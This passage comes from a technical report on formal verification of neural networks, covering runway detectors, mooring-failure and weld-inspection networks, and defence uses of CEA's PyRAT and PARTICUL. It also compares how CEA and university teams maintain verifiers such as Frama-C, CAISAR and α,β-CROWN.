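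They also tried to extend the result to the second stage, using another group's proofs about a network that finds runway corners. That network tolerated noise of only 0.00000001 if every test image had to pass, so they took this as the limit for both stages together. Even this limit is optimistic, because noise can move the first network's box and so change the crop that the second network receives, and neither set of proofs covers that change.

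The detectors that engineers would be more likely to install are even harder to verify. Raviv and colleagues tried to verify YOLOv5, which has 46 million parameters, on images reduced to 64 by 48 pixels, and every attempt ended in a counterexample or a timeout. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the YOLO benchmark at VNN-COMP replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels. Ladner and colleagues still list this reduced version for 2026. The benchmark's property requires only that at least one of the network's 845 boxes still detect the object, so a network could pass while also reporting runways that do not exist.

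### Airbus's own libraries

Airbus has written its own open-source verification libraries. The main one, decomon, calculates bounds for networks built in Keras, a common neural network library. Airbus' *Decomon* describes these bounds as affine functions of the changing input, meaning straight lines or their higher-dimensional equivalents.

Ducoffe (2025), in *Introducing DECOMON*, explains two ways to obtain them. The forward method moves from the input to the output and expresses each neuron in terms of the inputs. The backward method, CROWN, starts at the output and replaces each ReLU with a line above or below it. Suppose the output is 2 − y, where y = ReLU(x) and x lies in [−1, 3]. The upper edge of the band in the PyRAT example, 0.75x + 0.75, then gives

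2 − y ≥ 2 − (0.75x + 0.75) = 1.25 − 0.75x ≥ −1.

The minus sign is why a lower bound on the output needs an upper bound on y.

Ducoffe (2024) warns that the forward method does not scale to large images. The runway network's first layer has 524,288 neurons, and its input image has 196,608 values. Storing one coefficient for every pair would take about 10¹¹ coefficients, or roughly 400 gigabytes. The backward method needs only four formulas at the end, one for each edge of the box, but it first requires a range for every ReLU's input.

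A second library, Airobas, runs several methods in sequence. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) used it on Airbus's stress-prediction networks in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*. For one lightly trained network, decomon proved stability at 554 of the 558 test points where adversarial attacks had found no counterexample, and an exact solver proved it at the other four. The sequence took 16.6 seconds on an Apple M2 Pro processor, compared with 267 seconds for the exact solver alone. For a network trained for longer, the times were 320 and 1,091 seconds.

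PyRAT follows almost the same sequence, so Airbus and the CEA have built overlapping tools with practical differences. Decomon works directly on the Keras models that designers train, and they can include its bounds in training. PyRAT mainly reads ONNX files and has a sound mode that controls rounding errors. The Airbus family also includes a converter from ONNX to Keras and a link to the verifier Marabou. Airbus's XAirobas uses methods for explaining a network's decisions to guide the formal search, according to Boumazouza (2025).

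For the runway detector, Cohen and colleagues used Auto-LiRPA, the library on which α,β-CROWN is built, rather than decomon or PyRAT. Their second step accepts intervals from any verifier, so PyRAT could supply them too. The main obstacle with any of these tools is the detector's size. An exact solver can settle the hard cases for the stress networks, which have a few hundred ReLUs, but this is rarely possible for the detector, which has 918,000.

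### Fog, glare and a dirty lens

If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), as is usual, one grey level in an ordinary digital image is 1/255, or about 0.004. The largest noise in the table is therefore a fifth of a grey level, and the largest brightness change is two grey levels, far less than the change a passing cloud causes.

Fog mixes every pixel with white or grey. A simple formula for uniform fog of strength s is

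x′ = x + s(1 − x).

A light haze (s = 0.1) raises the value of dark asphalt from 0.2 to 0.28. This change of 0.08 is 100 times the largest noise in the table. A proof would have no chance of succeeding for this network if every pixel could change that much independently.

But haze changes all the pixels together. The formula has a single unknown, s, so a zonotope can represent the whole set of hazy images exactly with one noise symbol. Splitting the inputs also becomes practical again, because a verifier only has to divide the range of s. A brightness change also has a single unknown, which probably explains why the proofs tolerate ten times as much brightness change as noise. Proofs for haze therefore look feasible on small networks, although they would cover the formula and not real fog, which thickens with distance.

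Glare and dirt are harder to handle because they can hide part of the image completely. If a speck covers 20 by 20 pixels, its 1,200 colour values could each take any value, and the speck could be in any of 56,169 positions in a 256-by-256 image. Both also occur in the clear weather the camera system is meant for, so its designers cannot exclude them as easily as fog.

LARD 2.0 provides some of the tools for testing such conditions, since its two flight simulators can produce clouds, rain and darkness. But the published images show only clear weather, and Bougacha and colleagues leave the other conditions to future work.

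Others are trying to make the detector itself less sensitive. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, a study led from IRT Saint Exupéry, limit how much most layers can amplify a change. If a network g has a Lipschitz constant of L, then

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

for every image x and change δ. On clean LARD images, their detector scored 94.8, almost the same as the 95.1 of a standard one. Under an attack designed to make runways disappear, it scored 47.7 and the standard detector 16.0. The attack was tiny: spread evenly over a 1,024-by-1,024 image, it would change each value by about a seventh of a grey level, although an attacker can concentrate it on the runway. So even very small changes can matter, and proofs against them are not pointless.

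These results come from tests and are not proofs. The part of the network that positions the bounding box has no such limit, and Lébé and colleagues say that certified defences for object detectors are still at an early stage, though they cite a 2025 paper by Nirala and Sarkar on certified runway detection with YOLO.

Another approach is to check the network's answers during the flight. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), by Bougacha and colleagues, describes a landing system that estimates its own uncertainty and applies a consistency check borrowed from satellite navigation. The runway's four corners give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so corners that contradict each other reveal an error. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based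 Landing System* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the network's internal features, but acknowledges that fully explaining such a network is not feasible.

Such checks could detect glare or dirt that no proof had covered, but geometry alone cannot show that the system has found the wrong runway. The corners of a parallel runway of the same size are also consistent with each other, and 80% of commercial air traffic uses airports with more than one runway.

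## Uses outside civil aircraft: offshore platforms, car welds and defense projects

Outside aviation, the CEA has applied PyRAT to networks with a few physical inputs, like those in aviation's ACAS Xu, and to networks that process photographs, like those used to detect runways. Its clients in these other fields have published far less than Airbus and ONERA, so the methods are easier to assess than the results.

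### Broken mooring lines

Mooring lines tie a floating oil platform to the seabed. Over two decades, operators worldwide reported more than 20 failures of permanent mooring systems, according to Marine Insight's *DNV GL Develops ML Solution For Faster, Accurate Mooring Line Failure Detection*. In the worst cases the vessel drifted and the pipes that carry oil up from the seabed ruptured.

Sensors on the mooring lines can detect a break, but they may fail over time and are costly to replace. The CEA worked with Technip Energies, an energy engineering company, on neural networks that instead infer a break from the platform's movements. Lemesle and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Sidarta, O'Sullivan and Lim for the method. *An AI-Based Detection System for Mooring Line Failure* (Kang, Tcherniguin and colleagues, 2021) describes a later system from some of the same researchers that relies on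 satellite positioning and needs no measurements of wind or waves.

Simple mechanics explains why this can work. A moored platform swings slowly around its resting position, like a weight on a spring, with a period of roughly

T = 2π √((m + a) / k).

Here m is the platform's mass, a is the "added mass" of the water that moves with it, and k is the stiffness of the mooring. A broken line lowers k, so the period gets longer. If twelve lines contribute equally to the stiffness, losing one multiplies the period by √(12/11) ≈ 1.044, so a 100-second swing takes about 104 seconds. The period changes by the same amount if the tanks fill with oil and m + a grows by 9%, so the network needs the mass as well as the period. It also uses the platform's average heading. The network's output is either that the lines are intact or that one is broken, and one version identifies the group of lines that contains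 the break.

Kang and colleagues trained the network on simulations with a simplified model of the lines. It still worked when they tested it on more detailed simulations with sea conditions absent from the training data. It also recognised a line that had broken at the bottom, although in training the broken line had vanished completely. To test the whole monitoring system, they ran six-hour simulations, most with one break at a random moment. Every 20 minutes, the system analyses the latest two hours of data, so up to 2 hours and 20 minutes can pass after a break before it analyses only data from after the break. All of these tests used simulated platforms.

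Technip Energies wanted assurance that its neural networks would work correctly, cope with imprecise sensors and resist cyberattacks, according to the CEA's *Reliable neural network AIs, guaranteed* (2022). The CEA presents PyRAT as the result of that request, so this client probably influenced the tool early on. Lemesle and colleagues report that the collaboration defined and verified formal safety properties for the mooring networks, but they do not list the properties or give the size of the networks. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the proofs ruled out missed breaks, ruled out false alarms or only showed that the networks' answers were stable under sensor noise.

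A useful property could require the network to output "intact" for every mass in the normal range whenever the period is within 1% of its value for an intact mooring. Because that value depends on the mass, the allowed inputs do not form a box. An engineer could split the range of masses into narrow bands and give each band its own interval of periods, producing boxes that PyRAT can read directly.

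Such a proof would start from the period, but a positioning receiver's errors are measured in metres. Ordinary code calculates the period from two hours of positions, so somebody has to work out how much a position error can change the period. This is a version of the embedding gap, but it is harder to close than one that needs only a simple rescaling.

### Renault's welds

Renault photographs the weld seams on car bodies, and a human operator inspects every one because of the legal responsibility for safety. The company wants a network to approve the clear cases. Renault gave this task to Confiance.ai, and it later became a public competition, which Confiance AI's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge* describes in detail. The network labels each weld "OK", "KO" (defective) or "unknown", and the operator checks the unknown cases. Approving a defective weld is by far the most serious error.

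The competition's dataset has 22,851 images of three seams, of which only 500 show a defect. A network that always answered "OK" would be right 97.8% of the time but miss every defect. It would also pass every local robustness check, because its answer never changes. The most valuable proofs therefore show that no small change to a photograph of a known defect makes the network answer "OK".

CEA-List names checking the robustness of Renault's weld inspection among PyRAT's industrial uses. Lemesle and colleagues report that, through projects such as Confiance.ai, PyRAT provided local robustness guarantees for large image classifiers with inputs of up to 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. They do not say whether the weld classifiers were that large, how much noise the proofs allowed or what share of images passed. A claim of local robustness means little without the noise level, since doubling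 the noise removed most of the proofs for the runway detector.

The CEA says PyRAT can determine how scrambled an image can be before a network stops recognising it. In practice, a verifier usually finds only a range that contains this limit, as with the runway detector.

A production line also causes very different changes. The competition's ODD allows a seam to rotate by up to 10 degrees either way and to shift by 5 millimetres, about 100 pixels. It also covers a range of brightness and the blur caused by vibration. When a bright weld shifts across dark steel, some pixel values might rise from 0.2 to 0.8. To cover this, a local robustness property would have to let pixels change by 0.6 independently of each other. No classifier could satisfy that property, because most of the resulting images would look nothing like a weld.

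### Testing with AIMOS

For changes like these, the CEA developed AIMOS (AI Metamorphism Observing Software), the testing tool that CAISAR supports, within Confiance.ai. If T is a change to the input and S the change it should cause in the output, AIMOS tests whether

N(T(x)) = S(N(x)).

S leaves the answer unchanged for a blurred weld and swaps left and right turns for a mirrored aircraft encounter. Engineers don't need to know the correct answer for x, so they can use unlabelled photographs. However, a network that is consistently wrong will also pass the test.

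CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* describes two trials, one of them for Renault. The researchers automatically generated images of rear-axle welds with different focus and exposure. They ran several AI models on these images, measured how far each model's answers stayed accurate within preset limits, and ranked the models by stability. CEA-List gives no scores for the welds. Renault planned to add AIMOS to its quality control process, which suggests that its engineers found the ranking useful.

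In the other trial, on ACAS Xu networks that Airbus supplied, 42 of the 45 networks gave symmetrical advisories in more than 95% of cases. The other three did so in only 60% to 70%. The group averages in the CAISAR paper hide such outliers. Each group has nine networks, and if eight score 99% and one scores 65%, the average is still 95.2%, so engineers should look at each network separately. The test also does not show which advisory is wrong when two mirrored encounters produce inconsistent ones.

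### Where attacks replace proofs

*On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems* gives companies a procedure that combines proofs and tests. Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, from IRT SystemX and the CEA, recommend trying a formal proof first. If the network or its input is too large for one, engineers should attack the network instead, and strengthen it if an attack succeeds.

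The simplest attack they describe, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

L measures the network's error, and its gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each pixel increases that error. The attack changes every pixel by ε in that direction. A stronger version, projected gradient descent, repeats the step and brings the image back within a set distance of the original whenever it goes too far.

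An outsider who can only query the network has to estimate the gradient. They can do this directly by raising and lowering each input value slightly and comparing the results, which takes two queries per value. A single step on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would take 301,056 queries, so in practice attackers estimate only part of the gradient at a time. Renault's engineers can inspect their own networks, so they do not need to estimate the gradient this way.

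Gradient masking, one of the defenses that Khedher and colleagues list, shows why withstanding an attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a proof. Masking hides the gradient from attackers, so an attack that follows the gradient can fail even if inputs that fool the network still exist. A sound proof would rule out such inputs because it covers every allowed input, regardless of how an attacker searches.

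Khedher and colleagues also advise running attacks before a computationally demanding proof, as PyRAT does, because there is little point in trying to verify a network that an attack can already fool. They leave testing the full procedure on real industrial cases to future work and warn that methods for time series are not advanced enough. The mooring system largely avoids this problem because it condenses hours of positions into a few quantities before the network classifies them.

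### AInception and military networks

The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research in the EU, helped fund PyRAT through AInception, a project to defend military computer networks. The partners set out to build AI tools that detect hostile behaviour in logs and network traffic, explain the threat, choose a response and carry it out automatically. They also planned to combine these tools in a prototype and evaluate it with end users.

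Tena (2020), in *AI Framework for Improving Cyber Defence Operations*, gives the project's funding as €8,147,875.50 for the three years from December 2022 to November 2025. The Greek company Space Hellas led the project. The Austrian Institute of Technology's page of the same title lists seven supporting defense ministries and 18 partners from nine countries, including the CEA, Thales and Naval Group. An equal split would have given each partner about €450,000.

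The verification task is not public. Tena and AIT do not mention PyRAT, and Lemesle and colleagues name the project only as a source of funding. So it is impossible to tell whether PyRAT verified any of AInception's networks or whether the grant paid for general work on the tool.

Intrusion detection would be a sensible use for PyRAT. Khedher and colleagues describe an attacker who slightly alters malicious traffic so that a detector classifies it as harmless. Suppose an attack normally lasts 10 seconds and sends 2,000 bytes. The attacker can slow it down or add meaningless data, but cannot send less than the attack needs. An engineer could use PyRAT to try to prove that the detector still raises the alarm for every duration from 10 to 60 seconds and every size from 2,000 to 5,000 bytes. False alarms matter too, because AInception's tools were meant to respond automatically. An attacker who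 could make harmless traffic look hostile might cause the system to shut down its own services.

In April 2025, PyRAT and a second CEA tool, PARTICUL, won one of two prizes in a French defense ministry competition on securing AI, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Sécurisation de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025). The ministry's innovation agency and cyber defense command organised the competition, and the jury included experts from its AI agency, AMIAD, and its procurement agency, DGA. More than ten companies and laboratories took part. The other prize went to PRISM Eval, a company that tests large language models.

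The CEA's entry concerned attacks on image classifiers. ActuIA's *PRISM Eval and CEA-List, Winners of the AI Security Challenge* gives the example of an altered image that makes a civilian vehicle look hostile or a hostile one look civilian. The ministry doesn't name any network that the tools protected or give any test results. The prize shows that military experts found the idea promising, but it doesn't show that any French weapon or surveillance system uses it.

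### PyRAT with PARTICUL

CEA-List's *Countering threats to artificial intelligence systems*, published in October 2025, explains how PyRAT and PARTICUL are used together. Engineers use PyRAT at the end of training to prove that changes too small to see cannot alter the classifier's answer. PARTICUL runs during operation and checks for more visible attacks, such as a printed patch next to a vehicle.

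PARTICUL learns which parts recur in a set of images, without anyone labelling them, and builds a detector for each. For vehicles, these might be wheels or windows. It then gives each new image a confidence score based on whether it finds the expected parts. If the classifier reports an armoured vehicle but the detectors find few of the usual parts, the low score warns the operator. Engineers can also use the results of both tools to retrain the classifier.

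PARTICUL's evidence is empirical, so it can miss an attack. CEA-List gives no detection or false alarm rates. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, for example, and PARTICUL wrongly flags even 1% of the others, operators will see about 100 false alarms for each real attack.

There are probably also image changes that neither tool would cover. The proofs for the runway detector covered changes of less than a thousandth of the brightness range. A change ten times as large would be far more than PyRAT could cover in a proof for a network of that kind. It is still hard to see and leaves every wheel and window in place, so PARTICUL may well find nothing unusual. An attacker who knew about both tools would aim for changes of this size.

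### What made a proof possible

Engineers can use physics to define a region of inputs for which the mooring network's correct output is known. A proof over that region then covers platform states that nobody has simulated. Engineers can also define such a region for an intrusion detector that reads durations and byte counts, but not for one that reads raw logs.

Every proof about welds has to start from a photograph. Even if PyRAT proved robustness around all 22,851 images in the competition's dataset, the proofs would probably not cover the next weld on the production line, because its photograph would differ from every earlier one by more than the permitted noise. The limits on brightness, rotation and position do not solve this problem, because they describe how a weld is photographed rather than what a defect looks like.

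The military classifiers have the same limitation, but a local proof is more useful for them because an enemy searches for the worst case. A network that withstands 99% of random changes may still fail against the one the enemy chooses. Blur from vibration on a production line isn't chosen to hide a defect, so Renault can learn a great deal from AIMOS tests on typical images.

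## Who maintains the tools: CEA's permanent staff compared with university teams

An aircraft type can stay in service for decades, and engineers have to verify its software again whenever they change it. A manufacturer that relies on a verifier for certification needs it to keep working for just as long. An institute with permanent engineers seems more likely to maintain one for that long than a university group whose programmers leave once they finish their doctorates. The history of the CEA's older tools somewhat supports this view. But Airbus also relies on tools from academic groups and companies, and the CEA itself hires many temporary staff.

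### Caveat and the replacement of unit tests

The earliest precedent is Caveat, a CEA verifier for C programs. Airbus engineers published their first results with it in 1999 and began using it to develop flight software in 2002, according to *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, a 2009 account from Airbus and ONERA by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues. The engineers wanted a tool that ordinary developers could use. They also wanted it to replace the most tedious tests, because adding proofs to all the existing tests would only raise costs.

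Airbus used Caveat in place of unit tests, which check each C function separately against its detailed requirements. Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, describe this change for a critical application on the A380 airliner. A "unit proof" goes as follows:

1. While designing the program, engineers write each function's requirements as logical formulas.
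2. A programmer writes the function in C.
3. Caveat starts from the required result and works backwards through the code to calculate what must be true before the function runs.
4. Caveat tries to prove that this condition holds. If it fails, an engineer guides the proof by hand.

Suppose a function limits a command x to at most 20 degrees:

if x > 20 then y = 20, otherwise y = x.

The requirement is y ≤ 20. Working backwards from it gives 20 ≤ 20 for the first branch, which is always true, and x ≤ 20 for the second, which is true whenever the program takes that branch. The requirement therefore holds for every x, whereas a unit test might check only 19, 20 and 21.

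A function that always returned 0 would also satisfy this requirement. Airbus therefore had to use further proofs and reviews to convince the certification authorities that its formulas described everything each function should do. It also had to qualify Caveat by checking that the tool gave the expected results on a representative set of cases. Because Caveat analyzes source code, Airbus needed separate evidence that the compiled program behaved the same way. A manufacturer that wants to use a proof about a neural network faces all three tasks.

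*Testing or Formal Verification*, by Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, reports that Airbus and Dassault Aviation both found it cost-effective to replace tests with proofs. They saved on work that engineers have to repeat during maintenance. Employees of both companies co-wrote the article, so this is the users' own assessment.

### From Caveat to Frama-C

Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues report in *Formalise to automate* that by 2018 Airbus considered Caveat obsolete and was replacing it with WP, a component of the CEA's Frama-C platform. Airbus had then been using Caveat for about 16 years, much longer than a doctorate takes. This does not prove that the CEA maintained Caveat throughout, and the word "obsolete" suggests that the CEA had already moved its effort elsewhere.

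The CEA kept its expertise and its client. It had released Frama-C as open-source software in 2008, long before Airbus needed a replacement for Caveat. *From 80% to 99%*, a CEA talk (Correnson, 2017), presents a collaboration with Airbus to make WP's proofs more automatic. Correnson dates the replacement of unit tests to 2005, not 2002. Some of the same people worked on both Caveat and Frama-C, providing a continuity that a doctoral student could not. Patrick Baudin co-wrote the 1999 paper on Caveat and, 22 years later, an overview of Frama-C, *The dogged pursuit of bug-free C programs* (Baudin, Bobot and colleagues, 2021).

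Airbus also made itself less dependent on any one verifier. Its engineers now write requirements in an Airbus language called DCSL, and a compiler translates them into Frama-C's specification language or into tests. If Airbus has to replace Frama-C, it can change the compiler and keep the requirements. CAISAR gives users of neural network verifiers similar protection by letting them send one specification to several tools.

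The new process was promising but unfinished in 2018. Brahmi and colleagues estimated that unit proofs could cover about 90% of the code and that about 90% of the proofs were automatic, once engineers had supplied some facts about the program's loops. Airbus had hoped to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%, but expected to save 50% on its first two projects. It had no definite measurements yet.

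### Airbus's other suppliers

The CEA's tools were only part of Airbus's collection. The table shows how the main tools progressed between the two Airbus papers.

| Tool | Origin | What it does | Status in 2009 | Status in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat | CEA | Proves requirements of C functions | In use | Obsolete, being replaced |
| Frama-C | CEA, with Inria | Analyses C programs in several ways | Under study | Replacing Caveat |
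| Fluctuat | CEA | Bounds rounding errors | Under validation | On its way to developers |
| aiT | AbsInt, a German company | Bounds a program's running time | In use | In use |
| StackAnalyzer | AbsInt | Bounds a program's use of stack memory | In use | In use |
| Astrée | École normale supérieure, Paris | Proves the absence of run-time errors | Under validation | In use |
| CompCert | Inria | Compiles C programs with a proof that their behaviour is preserved | Under study | On its way to projects |

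Airbus adopted aiT and StackAnalyzer in the same period as Caveat, and both outlasted it. A company with paying customers can therefore maintain a verifier at least as well as a public institute. Astrée is an academic tool that reached industry. Researchers at the École normale supérieure, a university-level school, developed it in a project from 2003 to 2005. By 2009 it could analyse 500,000 lines of Airbus code, with almost no false alarms on the kind of control program it was designed for.

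Fluctuat is better evidence that an institute can support a tool for a long time. It calculates how far rounding can move a program's results from the exact ones. Airbus was validating it in 2009 and still transferring it to its developers in 2018. A university group would have had trouble justifying such a long wait, because a tool at that stage leads to few new papers. The research behind Fluctuat also helped later tools. For zonotopes that account for rounding errors, Lemesle and colleagues refer readers to Eric Goubault, who co-wrote a Fluctuat paper with Airbus.

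### Keeping an old version running

An aircraft manufacturer needs more than new releases. Airbus qualifies a tool for a specific set of options, processor, operating system and software libraries. Brahmi and colleagues explain that this once forced Airbus to keep obsolete computers, emulate them in software or pay for costly migrations. Airbus's new system detects when a tool has not passed its qualification tests in a given setting and runs the tests automatically.

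PyRAT could make this problem worse, because it relies on NumPy and PyTorch, which change often. A manufacturer would have to freeze the versions of all three or repeat the qualification tests after each update. University verifiers built on PyTorch have the same weakness. In 2040, somebody may still need to explain why the 2026 version gave a particular answer. Permanent staff are better suited to that work than doctoral students, because it doesn't earn anyone a doctorate.

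### Frama-C's releases and its temporary staff

Frama-C is the CEA's best evidence that it can maintain verification software. It has reached version 33 in 18 years, an average of one major version every six or seven months. Recent releases have kept that pace. Frama-C's *Tags* page dates version 31.0 to June 2025, version 32.0 to December 2025 and a corrected version, 32.1, to March 2026. The developers also replace old parts of the platform, such as the original graphical interface, which version 33 removes in favour of a new one.

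However, much of this work depends on people with temporary contracts. Since version 28, Frama-C's news page has advertised 15 jobs at CEA-List: seven internships, four postdoctoral posts, one doctoral post and three contracts of two or three years. One of the three-year contracts was to redesign the structure in which Frama-C stores the program it analyses, which almost every other part depends on. The CEA may advertise permanent jobs elsewhere, and temporary staff need experienced colleagues to supervise them. But the division of labour looks much like a university's, where professors stay and younger researchers write much of the code.

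The latest versions of Frama-C still extend its specification language, despite changes among the language's seven authors. Two of them, Benjamin Monate and Yannick Moy, were working for software companies when they co-wrote *Testing or Formal Verification*. A guidebook to Frama-C has 39 contributors, so knowledge of the platform no longer depends on a few people.

### The teams behind PyRAT and CAISAR

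The newer tools have a shorter but so far stable record. Augustin Lemesle, Julien Lehmann and Tristan Le Gall wrote the 2024 paper on PyRAT and made up its whole competition team in 2025. All three were still on the team in 2026, although Lehmann had moved to the software company OCamlPro. Sasha Cuau and Serge Durand had also joined by then. Durand had helped develop PyRAT's rule for splitting inputs in 2022.

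CAISAR 0.1, the first release, came with no ready-made program, so users had to compile the code or run it in Docker. In June 2023, after more than a year's work, the CEA announced version 0.2 in *New release of CAISAR, a platform for characterizing AI safety and robustness*. Version 0.2 came with the first manual and support for α,β-CROWN, nnenum and the VNN-LIB format. Developers could then add another verifier that reads VNN-LIB by editing two small files. CAISAR reached version 5.0 in December 2025, and version 6.0 has followed.

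Alberti and colleagues promise that CAISAR has "the durable support of CEA-List and a dedicated developing team". CAISAR's authorship supports this promise. Four of the five people who wrote the first CAISAR paper, in 2022, also wrote the 2025 paper, and the fifth, Lemesle, leads PyRAT's development. François Bobot worked on both Frama-C and CAISAR. The *caisar Documentation* page names a team in CEA-List's software safety laboratory as the maintainer, so users don't depend on a single person for answers.

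A "dedicated" team is not necessarily a permanent one. One of the six authors in 2025, Aymeric Varasse, listed an address at Software Heritage, an archive of source code. When the CEA announced version 0.2 of CAISAR, it also invited interns, doctoral students and people seeking fixed-term jobs to work on the tool.

### How much university teams change

The VNN-COMP reports list each tool's team, so readers can see who stayed from one year to the next. The table compares the 2025 teams listed by Kaulen and colleagues with the 2026 teams listed by Ladner and colleagues.

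| Tool | Institution | Team members in 2025 | Still on the team in 2026 | New in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | CEA-List | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| nnenum | Stony Brook University | 2 | 1 | 2 |

PyRAT kept its whole team, but so did two of the five university tools, and one year is too short to see the full effect of students graduating. The reports list a "student lead" and a "faculty advisor" for α,β-CROWN, and a student and a supervisor for nnenum in 2025. They do not give the job status of PyRAT's developers, so they do not establish that permanent staff develop it. It is reasonable to assume that Lemesle, at least, has a lasting position.

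The nnenum team fits the usual worry that university tools depend on students who leave. In 2025 the student was Ali Arjomandbigdeli, whose personal account hosted the code. In 2026 Doug Wehbe and Eli Pregerson replaced him, and the code moved to Wehbe's account. Stanley Bak, the professor, stayed throughout, so the team kept some of its knowledge of the tool. But a manufacturer that wanted a bug fixed would have had to track the software from one student to the next.

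NeuralSAT shows that a stable team does not guarantee an active tool. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of its code, so either the team entered an unchanged program or nobody updated the entry.

### Tools that stopped, and one that did not

Alberti and colleagues doubt the long-term usefulness of SAVer, a verifier from researchers at the University of Padua, because its development seems to have stopped. The warning is fair, though they develop a competing product. In their own experiment, SAVer still ran correctly and far faster than PyRAT. Software that does one narrow job well can remain useful for years without new features, until a change in the operating system or a file format breaks it.

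MN-BaB, from ETH Zurich, may be another case. Lemesle and colleagues cite it alongside α,β-CROWN as a state-of-the-art verifier, but it did not enter the competition in 2025 or 2026, though its team may have stayed away for other reasons. Caveat is a counterexample, since it became obsolete even though a large institute had developed it.

α,β-CROWN is the best argument against the CEA's supposed advantage, because it has won every competition since 2021 despite frequent changes in its team. Four of the five people who left its competition team after 2025 still contributed to the verifier in 2026. Huan Zhang, the faculty advisor, and Xiangru Zhong, the student lead, provided continuity. The developers have also built each new method on a shared library, auto_LiRPA, so new students do not have to start again.

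Academic rewards also give students a good reason to strengthen α,β-CROWN. The team lists separate research papers for most of the verifier's main improvements, including better bounds, its treatment of splits and support for more kinds of functions. Students have less reason to repair minor faults, such as the known bug in nnenum's code for reading ONNX files. But the CEA neglects some practical problems too. PyRAT was still slow on the networks that CAISAR, another CEA tool, prepared for it.

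Whether a tool's maintainers work for the CEA or a university is, by itself, a poor guide for a manufacturer. α,β-CROWN's record makes it a safer choice than most university tools for someone who needs the strongest proofs next year. The CEA has the better record of serving one aircraft maker over two decades, though it used a succession of tools.

### Why3 and the grants behind CAISAR

CAISAR depends on academic research because the CEA built it on Why3, which comes from researchers at Inria and the university in Orsay, near Paris. Frama-C's first releases included Why, the predecessor of Why3, according to its version list, and current versions still use Why3 to run solvers.

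The comparison between institutes and universities is less clear-cut, at least in France, because Inria is a public institute with its own permanent researchers and often forms joint teams with universities. If the Why3 team stopped work, the CEA would have to maintain a large amount of code that it did not originally write. It could do so because the code is open and CEA engineers have modified parts of it for CAISAR.

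The promise of "durable support" is also weakened by temporary funding. The same CAISAR paper acknowledges grants from two projects, SAIF and DeepGreen, under the French government's France 2030 investment plan. Both grants will end. Frama-C also draws on temporary funding. CEA-List mentions Decoder, a project under the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme, and LEIA, part of a French cybersecurity programme.

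Successive grants can support a tool for a long time. Airbus's work on program verification continued through DAEDALUS (2000–2002), ASTREE (2003–2005), CAT (from 2005) and U3CAT (from 2008). An institute can keep experienced people employed between projects more easily than a small university group can. However, each new grant pays for new research, so the CEA has to find time for routine repairs during that work or charge a client for them.

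### One open tool and one closed one

CAISAR has an open licence, the LGPL 2.1, which lets anyone use, inspect and change the code and lets companies use it with their own closed software. A company that distributes a modified version of CAISAR must make that version's source code available. This suits a platform that becomes more valuable as more people connect their verifiers to it. Alberti and colleagues also want teachers to use CAISAR in their classes and other developers to support its richer specifications. CAISAR's dependence on Why3, which has a similar licence, is probably another reason for the choice.

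PyRAT is closed-source under a CEA licence, most likely for financial reasons. CEA-List depends on outside funding, and a verifier that companies can't just download gives it something to offer them. The 2026 competition report says academics can get a free licence for research, which the 2025 report did not mention. This lets more researchers test PyRAT but does not help manufacturers.

If the CEA stopped work on the tools, a client could maintain CAISAR itself or pay another company to do so. It could keep running an old copy of PyRAT, but without the source code it could not fix bugs or adapt the program to new hardware. A sensible client would therefore ask the CEA to deposit PyRAT's source code with a third party, who would release it if support ended. It should also write its properties in CAISAR's language or VNN-LIB so that it can use them with another verifier.

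Open code has advantages even while support continues. Airbus helped build its own additions to Frama-C, including Fan-C, which checks how data moves through a program and provides evidence for Airbus's certification work. When the verifier Marabou gave wrong results in CAISAR's experiments, the CEA team could trace the problem to an inconsistency between two versions of the tool. Outsiders who get a strange result from PyRAT can only report it and wait for a response.

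A tool with a closed licence can still be qualified, as Airbus did with the commercial products aiT and StackAnalyzer. But PyRAT's closed licence leaves a manufacturer dependent on the CEA for any evidence about the tool's development. Some open university tools also rely on closed software. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use the commercial solver Gurobi for some tasks, and CORA and NNV need MATLAB, so an inspector who can read the verifier's code may still be unable to read all the code behind a proof.

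### What AI-written code may change

Bak and Wehbe built Vibecheck in two months with an AI programming agent, which makes the loss of a verifier less serious than it used to be. If a supplier abandons a tool, a small team may now be able to write a comparable replacement fairly quickly. The client would still have to qualify the new tool and repeat its proofs, so establishing trust would take more effort in the long term than writing code.

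Easier programming may also lead research groups to write new tools instead of repairing old ones. Bak's group entered both Vibecheck and its older tool, nnenum, in 2026, and Vibecheck did far better. With limited time, the group has little reason to keep improving nnenum. Starting again is good for research but inconvenient for anyone who already relies on nnenum in a verification process.

The CEA is also exploring AI for its own tools. In November 2025, the Frama-C team advertised an internship on AI agents that write specifications for programs and verify them. The earlier Decoder project generated formal specifications from documents in ordinary language. Such tools could save engineers much of the work of writing requirements. But if an agent formalizes a requirement incorrectly, a verifier may prove the wrong property without any warning, so an engineer who knows the aircraft still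 has to check the agent's specifications.
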